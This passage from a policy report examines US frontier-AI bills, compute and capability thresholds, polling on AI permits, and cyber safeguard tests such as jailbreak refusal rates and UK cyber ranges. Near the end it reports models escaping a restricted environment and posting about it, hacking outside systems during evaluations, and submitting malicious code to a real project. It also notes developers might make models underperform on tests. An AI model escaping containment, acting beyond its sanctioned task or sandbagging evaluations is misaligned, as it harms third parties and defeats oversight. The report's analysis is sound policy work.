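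The requirement that a risk be "imminent" is also weaker than it sounds. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would therefore have to show that the risk exists now, but not that an attack is about to happen. A court might still read "imminent" more strictly, particularly if the company's main product was at stake.

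Under Anthropic's bill, by contrast, the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted by Hashim, noted that the bill does not also tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The harm threshold is the same as in the FRONTIER Act, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), but the required proof differs. In June Anthropic had favoured letting governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. By October its bill required the department to show an imminent catastrophic risk,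 according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, though he agreed that the bar must not be so high that the power is never used. He compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, and that even under workplace law an official can obtain a restraining order without notice. He thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards.

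Anthropic has good reason to fear that the government would abuse a power to stop models. On 12 June 2026 the government used an export control directive to suspend Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide, after another company reported a way around its safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without saying what had changed, according to Sexton, who doubts that a rival's model would have been treated the same way. But the Anthropic bill would leave export controls in place, by Cimino's own account. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would make stopping a model easier than the Anthropic bill would, but it would also protect companies better from improvised orders.

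A permit has the opposite weakness, because a hostile administration could deny one by saying it was not satisfied, and the company would have to prove its case to officials who disliked it. Sexton acknowledges that future governments could misuse a power over releases. A permit law would need a deadline for decisions, written reasons and a quick appeal. It would also need to set an acceptable level of risk, because no developer can prove that a model will never cause harm. The FRONTIER Act's standard for its evaluators is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. Congress could require developers to meet that standard to get a permit, though a very useful model could then pass with a larger risk than a less useful one.

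### Three models and three kinds of threshold

Nobody has to prove anything about a model unless the law covers it. Three hypothetical models can each break into a defended computer network. An established American company trained the first, the large model, with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. An American start-up trained the second, the efficient model, with 6 × 10²⁵. A foreign company trained the third, an open-weight model, with 4 × 10²⁵.

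| | Large model | Efficient model | Foreign open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Developer's revenue per year | $4 billion | $200 million | $80 million |
| Developer's AI spending per year | $6 billion | $1.2 billion | $400 million |
| **Test:** more than 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **Test:** more than $500 million in revenue | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
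| **Test:** more than 10²⁵ operations, and either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| **Test:** can break into the network | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The 10²⁶ threshold appears in S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, and the $500 million threshold appears in the June draft. The combined test comes from Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The spending part of that test covers a start-up that has raised a lot of money but sold little. The three models are equally dangerous, but only the capability test covers all of them.

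Legislators have practical reasons to prefer the cruder tests. Before training starts, a company knows how much computing power and money it will use, whereas a capability test has to wait for a finished model. A developer could also try to avoid regulation by making its model perform badly on the test. The regulator might have to download the foreign company's model and test it after release, when attackers could download it too.

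A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations on the day a law passes would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. In the example, a start-up could match the large model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations after about eight months, and the foreign company could match it with 4 × 10²⁵ after about eleven months if its methods were as good.

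The FRONTIER Act would take longer than that to come fully into force. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing evaluators, and the largest developers would have to hire an evaluator within a year after the department licensed the first suitable one. If the whole process took eighteen months, a developer could by then reach the original level of ability with about a fifteenth of the computing power.

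A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations may already miss some frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) added that outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. The figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text, as a forum user noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so it is comparable with the measure in the FRONTIER Act. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, a rule set at that level would cover only a few of the company's models.

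The FRONTIER Act would tell the Commerce Department to choose thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency, but would then allow it only to raise them. Raising a threshold makes sense if the purpose is to regulate only the few largest developers, since computing gets cheaper and ordinary companies may cross 10²⁶ with ordinary products. Stopping models from helping attackers would instead require lowering the threshold.

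Another possible measure is pretraining loss, or how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based on this measure and wait at each limit until they can understand and monitor the models better. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that using loss as a limit has drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a rule based on it alone could miss a model that became dangerous at that stage.

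### Open-weight and foreign models

As written, these bills would still apply to a company that gives its model away. S. 2938 counts an open-source release as deployment, according to LegisLetter. The FRONTIER Act applies to developers in interstate or foreign commerce and treats publishing a model's parameters as a possible reason for a new risk assessment. An emergency order would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

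Such an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the model. The shutdown powers in the AI Kill Switch Act likewise work only while the developer runs the model on machines it controls. A rule that applies before release could stop an American developer from publishing dangerous parameters, but a foreign company with no American staff, customers or assets could ignore it.

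The United States has more control over who uses foreign models within its borders. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, and from buying products built on those systems for sensitive work. This would give foreign developers who want American customers a reason to submit to testing. Neither this ban nor a permit would stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy of a model.

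### Rules without agreed measurements

Critics say these proposals would have Congress order tests that nobody yet knows how to run. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, reviewers objected that the evaluation methods, the supply of certified assessors and the measures of loss of control do not exist. They thought OpenAI had compressed several years of work into single sentences. They worried most that Congress could override state laws at once, leaving a gap until the federal tests were ready. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen made a similar complaint about the June draft in Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*.

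Supporters reply that the rules can start simple and improve. OpenAI's proposal would give CAISI new duties only as it acquired the people, equipment and money to carry them out. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies applying to be evaluators would propose their own tests and explain how they would keep them current, so Congress would not have to choose the tests in advance. The Commerce Department would revoke an evaluator's licence if new technology made the evaluator's methods obsolete, and would review its own rules on safety frameworks every year.

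This is a good answer where the agency can revise the rules. That is true of the evaluators' methods in the FRONTIER Act but not of its thresholds. Nor is it true of the Anthropic bill, under which the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of the auditing group AVERI, who argued that a law overriding state rules should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time". The Illinois General Assembly acknowledged in its bill that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary. That is candid, but it leaves the change to a future legislature that may have lost interest.

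A permit system could combine the two kinds of test. Training compute would determine which models a regulator had to examine, and a capability test would determine which of those needed a permit with cyber and biological conditions. A harmless model would need only one examination, so the compute threshold could be low. The threshold would also have to keep falling as developers needed less compute to reach the same abilities. If that requirement fell sixfold in a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10²⁴. Each reduction would bring in more developers, many of them too small to have lawyers.

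## Whether benefits and safeguards win public acceptance

The case for a permit depends on visible benefits and credible safeguards making people accept AI. Polls show that large majorities of Americans want rules for AI, so the sponsors of these bills have public support, but polls are poor evidence of what would change people's minds. Experiments and the history of unpopular building projects therefore matter too.

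### What Americans tell pollsters

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for, which can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent did.

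Two polls from September 2026 found the same mood. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents one by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC. The other, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had 1,202 respondents, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

| Poll (2026) | Adults | Choice offered | Negative | Positive |
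|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | AI will do more harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% | 34% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% | 8% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Bad or good for society | 57% | 42% |

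The share of people who answer positively depends heavily on the options they are given. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent took, while people had to choose between good and bad in the October poll. The answer options don't explain the trend as easily. Concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021, with slightly different wording, and by more than five to one in 2026.

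Support for safeguards is higher still. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. Asked to choose, 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). When Gallup asked about tests before release, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to run them.

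All of these answers are consistent with support for a permit, but most are also consistent with support for something weaker. A voter who wants independent standards might be satisfied with the private evaluators in the FRONTIER Act. Quinnipiac came closest to asking about a permit's central requirement, that companies get approval before they operate a system. Given four views on the pace of development, 30 per cent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent preferred slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

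A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had reported that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers proved their systems safe. The institute campaigns for such measures, but its figure could exceed Quinnipiac's 30 per cent even without bias, because many people who would agree to a pause may prefer a slowdown when a pollster offers one.

### Whom people would trust with a permit

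Americans have little faith in anyone who might run the system. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet when Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, the industry came first with 28 per cent, followed by state governments (26 per cent) and Congress (24 per cent). Only 11 per cent chose the president, whose appointees would run a federal licensing agency. In Gallup's survey, 54 per cent wanted the government to write the rules and 53 per cent wanted companies to write a shared set, so some people must have wanted both.

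Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party would do better on 13 issues, and 49 per cent answered "neither" on AI, a larger share than on any other issue, including corruption. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent said that neither could do a good job. This leaves room for a bill with sponsors from both parties, but a permit could draw little credibility from either of them. A Fox News poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* also found that voters overwhelmingly think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate properly.

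Independent testers could supply some of the missing trust if people believed they were independent. In an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen points out that AI companies have often paid the reviewers who test their models and hired away the reviewers' staff. He suggests that the companies instead fund a separate non-profit body to pay reviewers. The White House has its own voluntary process for evaluating cyber risks but has disclosed little about it. Safeguards that outsiders cannot inspect may still stop attacks, but they give the public no reason to feel safer.

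### Concern and votes

People can worry about AI without voting on it. Most AI polls do not measure salience, the weight an issue carries in a voter's decision. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But respondents could call every goal on the list important, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. They did not have to weigh AI against rent or food prices.

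Other October results have the same limitation. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. In the AP-NORC poll, two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though some of them would presumably disapprove of his handling of almost any issue.

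Many people at least worry about the kind of misuse that a permit's cyber and biological safeguards are meant to address. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents called hacking of secure computer systems a high risk, more than for any other risk listed, including job losses (65 per cent) and human extinction (33 per cent). Quinnipiac's respondents were also more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33 per cent).

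Concern about AI has begun to divide along party lines. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives worried that AI might end humanity; the figures are now 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans consider the risks very serious. More than half of Republicans still think AI is developing too fast, according to AP-NORC, so the parties differ so far in how strongly they worry. The divide would matter most after a change of government, because a Republican administration that weakened a permit would upset fewer of its own voters than a Democratic one would.

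### Use without enthusiasm

The benefits of using AI do not seem to guarantee public acceptance. Gallup found that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern it called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Even so, the same research found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found distrust almost entirely in the rich English-speaking countries.

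Comparisons between countries cannot settle the claim that benefits win public acceptance. Rich and poor countries differ in their job markets, news media and trust in business, and within each country daily users could still be the people most content with AI. The American trend is harder to reconcile with that claim because it follows one country over time. Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since 2024, with about a quarter of adults using one daily, yet more people expected AI to affect them negatively than positively. The Quinnipiac University Poll's March release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also reported more use and more negative views.

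The October ABC News poll suggests one reason. Half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but only 42 per cent said it was good for society. So at least 7 per cent of adults said AI was good for them but did not say it was good for society. More useful products might not win these people over, because their doubts are about AI's effect on others.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found excitement and nervousness about AI almost equally common, often in the same people. Ipsos can detect this overlap because it asks separately about the statements that products and services using AI "make me excited" and "make me nervous" (Stanford HAI, 2026). A question like Pew's, which asks which feeling is stronger, hides how many people have both. Stanford HAI, an AI institute, reports that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks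 rose from 55 to 59 per cent after 2024. In Britain, the share fell from 46 per cent in 2023 to 38 per cent in 2026, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026).

### Experiments on risk and benefit

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's views of a technology's benefits affect how much risk they will accept. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) reports a study in which 76 people in Oregon rated 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, vaccinations and handguns. Participants would tolerate more risk from those they considered more beneficial, but they also wanted many of the 30 to be safer than they were.

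Later work found that people do not judge risk and benefit independently. People who see large benefits in a technology usually see small risks in it, even though a very useful technology may also be very dangerous. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) traced this pattern to whether a person liked or disliked the technology overall. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson, 2000) tested this explanation experimentally. Participants given less time to reason linked low risk to high benefit more strongly. In a second experiment, students read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, though the text contained no information about risk. Reading that the risk was low made the benefits seem larger.

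This is the best evidence for the psychology behind the proposal. It implies that a trusted safeguard could make AI look more useful, that a useful product could make AI look safer, and that one bad failure could make AI look both less safe and less useful. But the participants were mostly students who gave their ratings minutes after reading a paragraph, and giving a rating is quite different from accepting an industry for a decade. By requiring a permit, the government would also send a mixed message, since it would be announcing that the technology is dangerous enough to need one.

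Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, showing them headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which worried people more throughout. Campaigners for a permit can therefore talk about pathogens without distracting people from discrimination or job losses. But since one worry about AI does not seem to displace another, a permit that eased the fear of pathogens might leave the other worries unchanged.

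A March 2026 study by the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. On an index that set environmental harm, the most mobilising topic, at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people responded more to current harm than to harm expected later. This is discouraging for supporters of a permit, because an epidemic that was prevented is unlikely to make people angry, although a hospital shut down by an AI-assisted hacker might.

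None of the participants in these experiments were told that a regulator had checked and approved a model. A study that included this information and varied who the regulator was would test the safeguards claim much more directly.

### Offering communities money

Companies and governments often try to win consent for an unpopular project by sharing its benefits. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste. Their paper *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) reports that 50.8 per cent said they would accept the repository before any payment was mentioned. The researchers then repeated the question, adding that parliament had decided to pay every resident a yearly sum, which ranged from $2,175 to $6,525 across versions of the survey. Support fell to 24.6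 per cent. When the researchers raised the offer for people who had refused, only one person agreed to accept the repository.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's explanation was that many residents had been willing to do their duty as citizens, but the offer of money made them see the project as a deal, and a poor one. People might also have taken a generous offer as a sign of greater danger, but few said so when asked. One weakness of the design is that the same people answered twice and may have grown suspicious of the second question. Voters in the surrounding canton rejected the project in real referendums in 1995 and 2002, though those votes had many causes besides compensation.

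Research on wind farms has since shown that payments do not always backfire. Hoen and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,705 Americans living within five miles of a turbine. Fifty-seven per cent felt positive about it and 8 per cent negative, and people who thought the planning process had been fair tended to be more positive. Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen (2020) studied Danish projects where the law required developers to compensate neighbours or offer them shares, and found that many residents still regarded the schemes as bribes. In an English experiment by Walker, Russel and Kurz (2017), people supported a wind farm more when they read that public policy called for the payments than when the developer appeared to have volunteered them.

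The last result is modestly encouraging for a permit, because it suggests that people judge the same benefit differently when a public rule backs it. The analogy is limited, though, because a village can refuse a repository and its residents know exactly what would arrive and where, whereas the public doesn't vote on whether a frontier model goes on sale. The model's risks also fall on people everywhere, including those who never use it. Finally, the Swiss villagers received money unrelated to the waste, whereas a better diagnosis comes from the AI and may not feel like a bribe.

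### Data centres

Opposition to data centres is the closest existing test of local consent to AI. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones anywhere in the country, and more oppose one in their own community, according to ABC News. By spring 2026 more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against projects. Local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A petition with about 1,800 signatures ended one project in Pennsylvania. By contrast, the campaign group PauseAI's largest protest to that point, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people.

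Even a small cost can reduce public support for data centres. In a Politico poll described by RealClearPolling, 37 per cent at first supported a data centre in their area and 28 per cent opposed it. That result was far more favourable than ABC's, which shows how much wording matters. Support fell to 23 per cent if the data centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it added $50. Asked for their biggest concern, 29 per cent named higher electricity costs, 24 per cent blackouts and 21 per cent job losses.

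These campaigns show how much the issue matters to people better than any rating scale, because residents gave up evenings and blocked real investments. But they are weak evidence of demand for safeguards, since residents mostly objected to noise, water use and power bills, which a permit would not change. They might still support a permit because they would welcome anything that slows the companies. Their support would help pass a law, but it could fade once their electricity bills came down.

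### Benefits people can see

Some of AI's benefits are already impressive. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a Microsoft AI system that worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, as a doctor would. It correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the rates were 80 and 47 per cent. If the results were the same for real patients, the system would correctly diagnose 330 more of every 1,000 emergency patients than the physicians would.

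Few voters will have noticed such a gain, though. The cases were simulations, and patients benefit only after hospitals buy the system and doctors act on its advice. Even then, a patient who gets the right diagnosis seldom knows that another doctor would have missed it. In the ABC News poll, only 34 per cent of Americans saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, about as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Only 35 per cent of Britons told Ipsos that AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past few years, compared with an average of 54 per cent across 32 countries.

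The economic gains are also hard to see, but because most of the money goes to construction firms, their workers and shareholders. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". On a GDP of roughly $30 trillion, 0.3 per cent is $90 billion, or about $350 per adult if shared equally. That is nearly six times the $60 a year that cut support for a local data centre by 14 percentage points, but most people don't receive an equal share of the gains, and the $60 would appear on everyone's electricity bill.

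The public expects high earners and technology giants to benefit from AI and low-paid workers to be at risk, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, which draws on an *Economist*/YouGov poll. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) had already found that people with lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat, while those with higher incomes tended to see it as a benefit. The benefits half of the proposal may therefore fail to win public acceptance unless more people share in the gains, even if AI becomes much more useful.

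### A permit that delays something useful

Quinnipiac's 86 per cent is probably weak evidence that people would accept a permit's drawbacks. The only drawback the question mentioned was slower AI development, which most respondents probably welcomed, since 64 per cent of Americans already think AI is developing too fast. A better question would name a loss that respondents cared about.

Suppose a regulator held back a new model for six months because its developer could not show that the misuse filters worked. Hospitals had planned to use the model for diagnosis, and the previous version misses cases that the new one catches. Newspapers could interview the families of misdiagnosed patients, while the agency could reply only that the delay might have prevented someone from making a pathogen. Pollsters have good figures on whether people want safety in general, but almost none on which side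 they would take in that dispute. Responses to Politico's electricity question suggest that support can shrink quickly once people are given a specific price, though paying a bill is different from waiting for a product.

Researchers could test what affects public support for a permit before Congress passes anything. They could describe the same permit to everyone but randomly vary the length of the delay, the usefulness of the product, the chance of an attack and the body that makes the decision. Repeating the study a year later would show whether support depends on recent news. Quinnipiac's September poll followed a summer of reports about AI agents escaping their test environments, so its respondents may have been in the alarmed stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle. But the share expecting more harm than good had hardly changed since March, which suggests that pessimism does not rise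 and fall with each incident. An agency that had delayed a popular medical product during a year with few AI incidents would also need public loyalty to the agency itself, which is different from pessimism about AI.

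## Tests of cyber safeguards

A regulator that held back a popular model would have to defend the tests behind its decision. Cyber security testers have become good at finding out what a model can do, but testing whether its safeguards would stop a determined criminal is much harder. A permit would depend on both kinds of test.

### Capability and protection

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can carry out an attack. If the model succeeds, it clearly has the ability, but if it fails, the testers may have given it too little time or poor instructions. In a safeguard test, the protections stay on and the testers act as criminals, trying to get help that the model should refuse. If they find a reliable way around the safeguards, the safeguards are inadequate, since an attacker needs only one. If they find none, they may have missed one that exists.

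Under a permit, a model that could not hack anything would need no cyber conditions. A model that could hack might still go on sale if its safeguards held, but if they failed, the developer would have to repair them and apply again. Exempting a model because it could not hack, or approving safeguards because nobody got past them, is risky because both decisions rely on failed attempts.

OpenAI has published one safeguard figure for GPT-6 Astra, from its own jailbreak tests, which try to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether that is good enough depends on what the attacker needs. If every try had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who needed one answer and could try ten times would get it about 59 per cent of the time, while one who needed three answers in a row, without retries,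 would succeed about once in 1,600 attempts. Real attackers retry and learn from each refusal, but they also risk losing their accounts. A regulator would therefore do better to specify which attack the safeguards have to stop, and how hard the testers should try, than to set a minimum refusal rate. Even if many test attacks failed, there would still be some chance of a gap.

### The British cyber ranges

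The most detailed public measurements of capability come from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models before and after release. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out an attack alone. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of a company's network. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

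In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a cyber range called The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model averaged 16, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. No model had finished Cooling Tower when Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* appeared, but the AI Security Institute reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it.

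| Reported (2026) | Range | Model | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
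| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The spring networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months on it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solve, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At $168 per network, a gang with a copy of the model that lacked safeguards could attack a hundred similar networks for $16,800.

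These results would easily justify requiring cyber safeguards for both Astra models. Exempting GPT-5.6 Sol would be harder to justify. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute acknowledged the model might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts. In the April tests, performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A regulator would also have to set a limit for its tests, and an attacker could use more tokens than that.

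Requiring a permit above a fixed test score would also cause problems. Mythos Preview's published scores on expert-level hacking exercises include 73 per cent and 68.6 per cent, perhaps because the sets of exercises differed. If the threshold were 70 per cent, whether the model needed a permit would depend on which score the regulator used. The newer version of Mythos Preview then doubled the original's success rate on The Last Ones, so the regulator would need to test updates as well as new models.

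Tests also become outdated. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The British institute expected the Zero Energy test to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used. A licensing agency would therefore need money for new tests every year.

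### Networks with defenders

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the test measured. It did not test whether they could stay hidden on a live network or do real damage there.

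AI models may have improved least at avoiding detection. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol the same sets of short challenges. Astra scored 100 per cent on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52 per cent on evasion, where Sol scored 51 per cent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

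That is hard to reconcile with the British results, in which the same model beat a hardened network in every completed run. The extra starting access may explain the difference, or the testers may mean different things by "hardened". The definition would matter a great deal under a permit. Under OpenAI's own rules, a model reaches "Critical", the top cyber risk level, if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The British institute said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, but a company that wanted to avoid such a rating could cite Irregular's results. OpenAI acted before the evidence was conclusive, saying before it released GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out Critical capability. A permit system would treat unresolved doubt the same way.

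The institute switched off the cyber safeguards for the range tests, so the results do not apply to the models as the public uses them. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on higher-risk requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. With only the evidence described here, a regulator would have an outside measurement of the danger but would have to rely on the company's own measurement of its safeguards. Nguyen noted in the Council on Foreign Relations essay that in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators the same access as employees and the right to publish with limited redactions. A permit could legally require the companies to keep those promises.

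A permit system would also have to allow enough time to study the test results. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November. A permit office working to that schedule would have had four days.

### Models that reached outside systems

Tests of dangerous abilities can do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of the cases involved only basic techniques. Before that, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview escaped a restricted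 environment and then posted about the escape on public websites, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

Government testers had the same problem. According to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), an agent running Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a routine cyber evaluation, though no harm resulted. The institute published a report on the agent's unsanctioned behaviour, and in October it described how it had tightened its security.

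A permit that applied only to public release would not have covered any of these tests. To cover them, it would have to apply before release and require secure test environments, staff who can stop a run, and a duty to warn the victim and the regulator. OpenAI says it now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use, and a permit could require every developer to do the same.

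The regulator and its contractors would need to follow the same rules, because a permit law would lead to many more tests with the safeguards off. If a model broke into a hospital's computer systems during one of these tests, the regulator would be to blame for the kind of accident it was supposed to prevent, and its opponents would have one of their best arguments for abolishing it.

### The same skill for attack and defence

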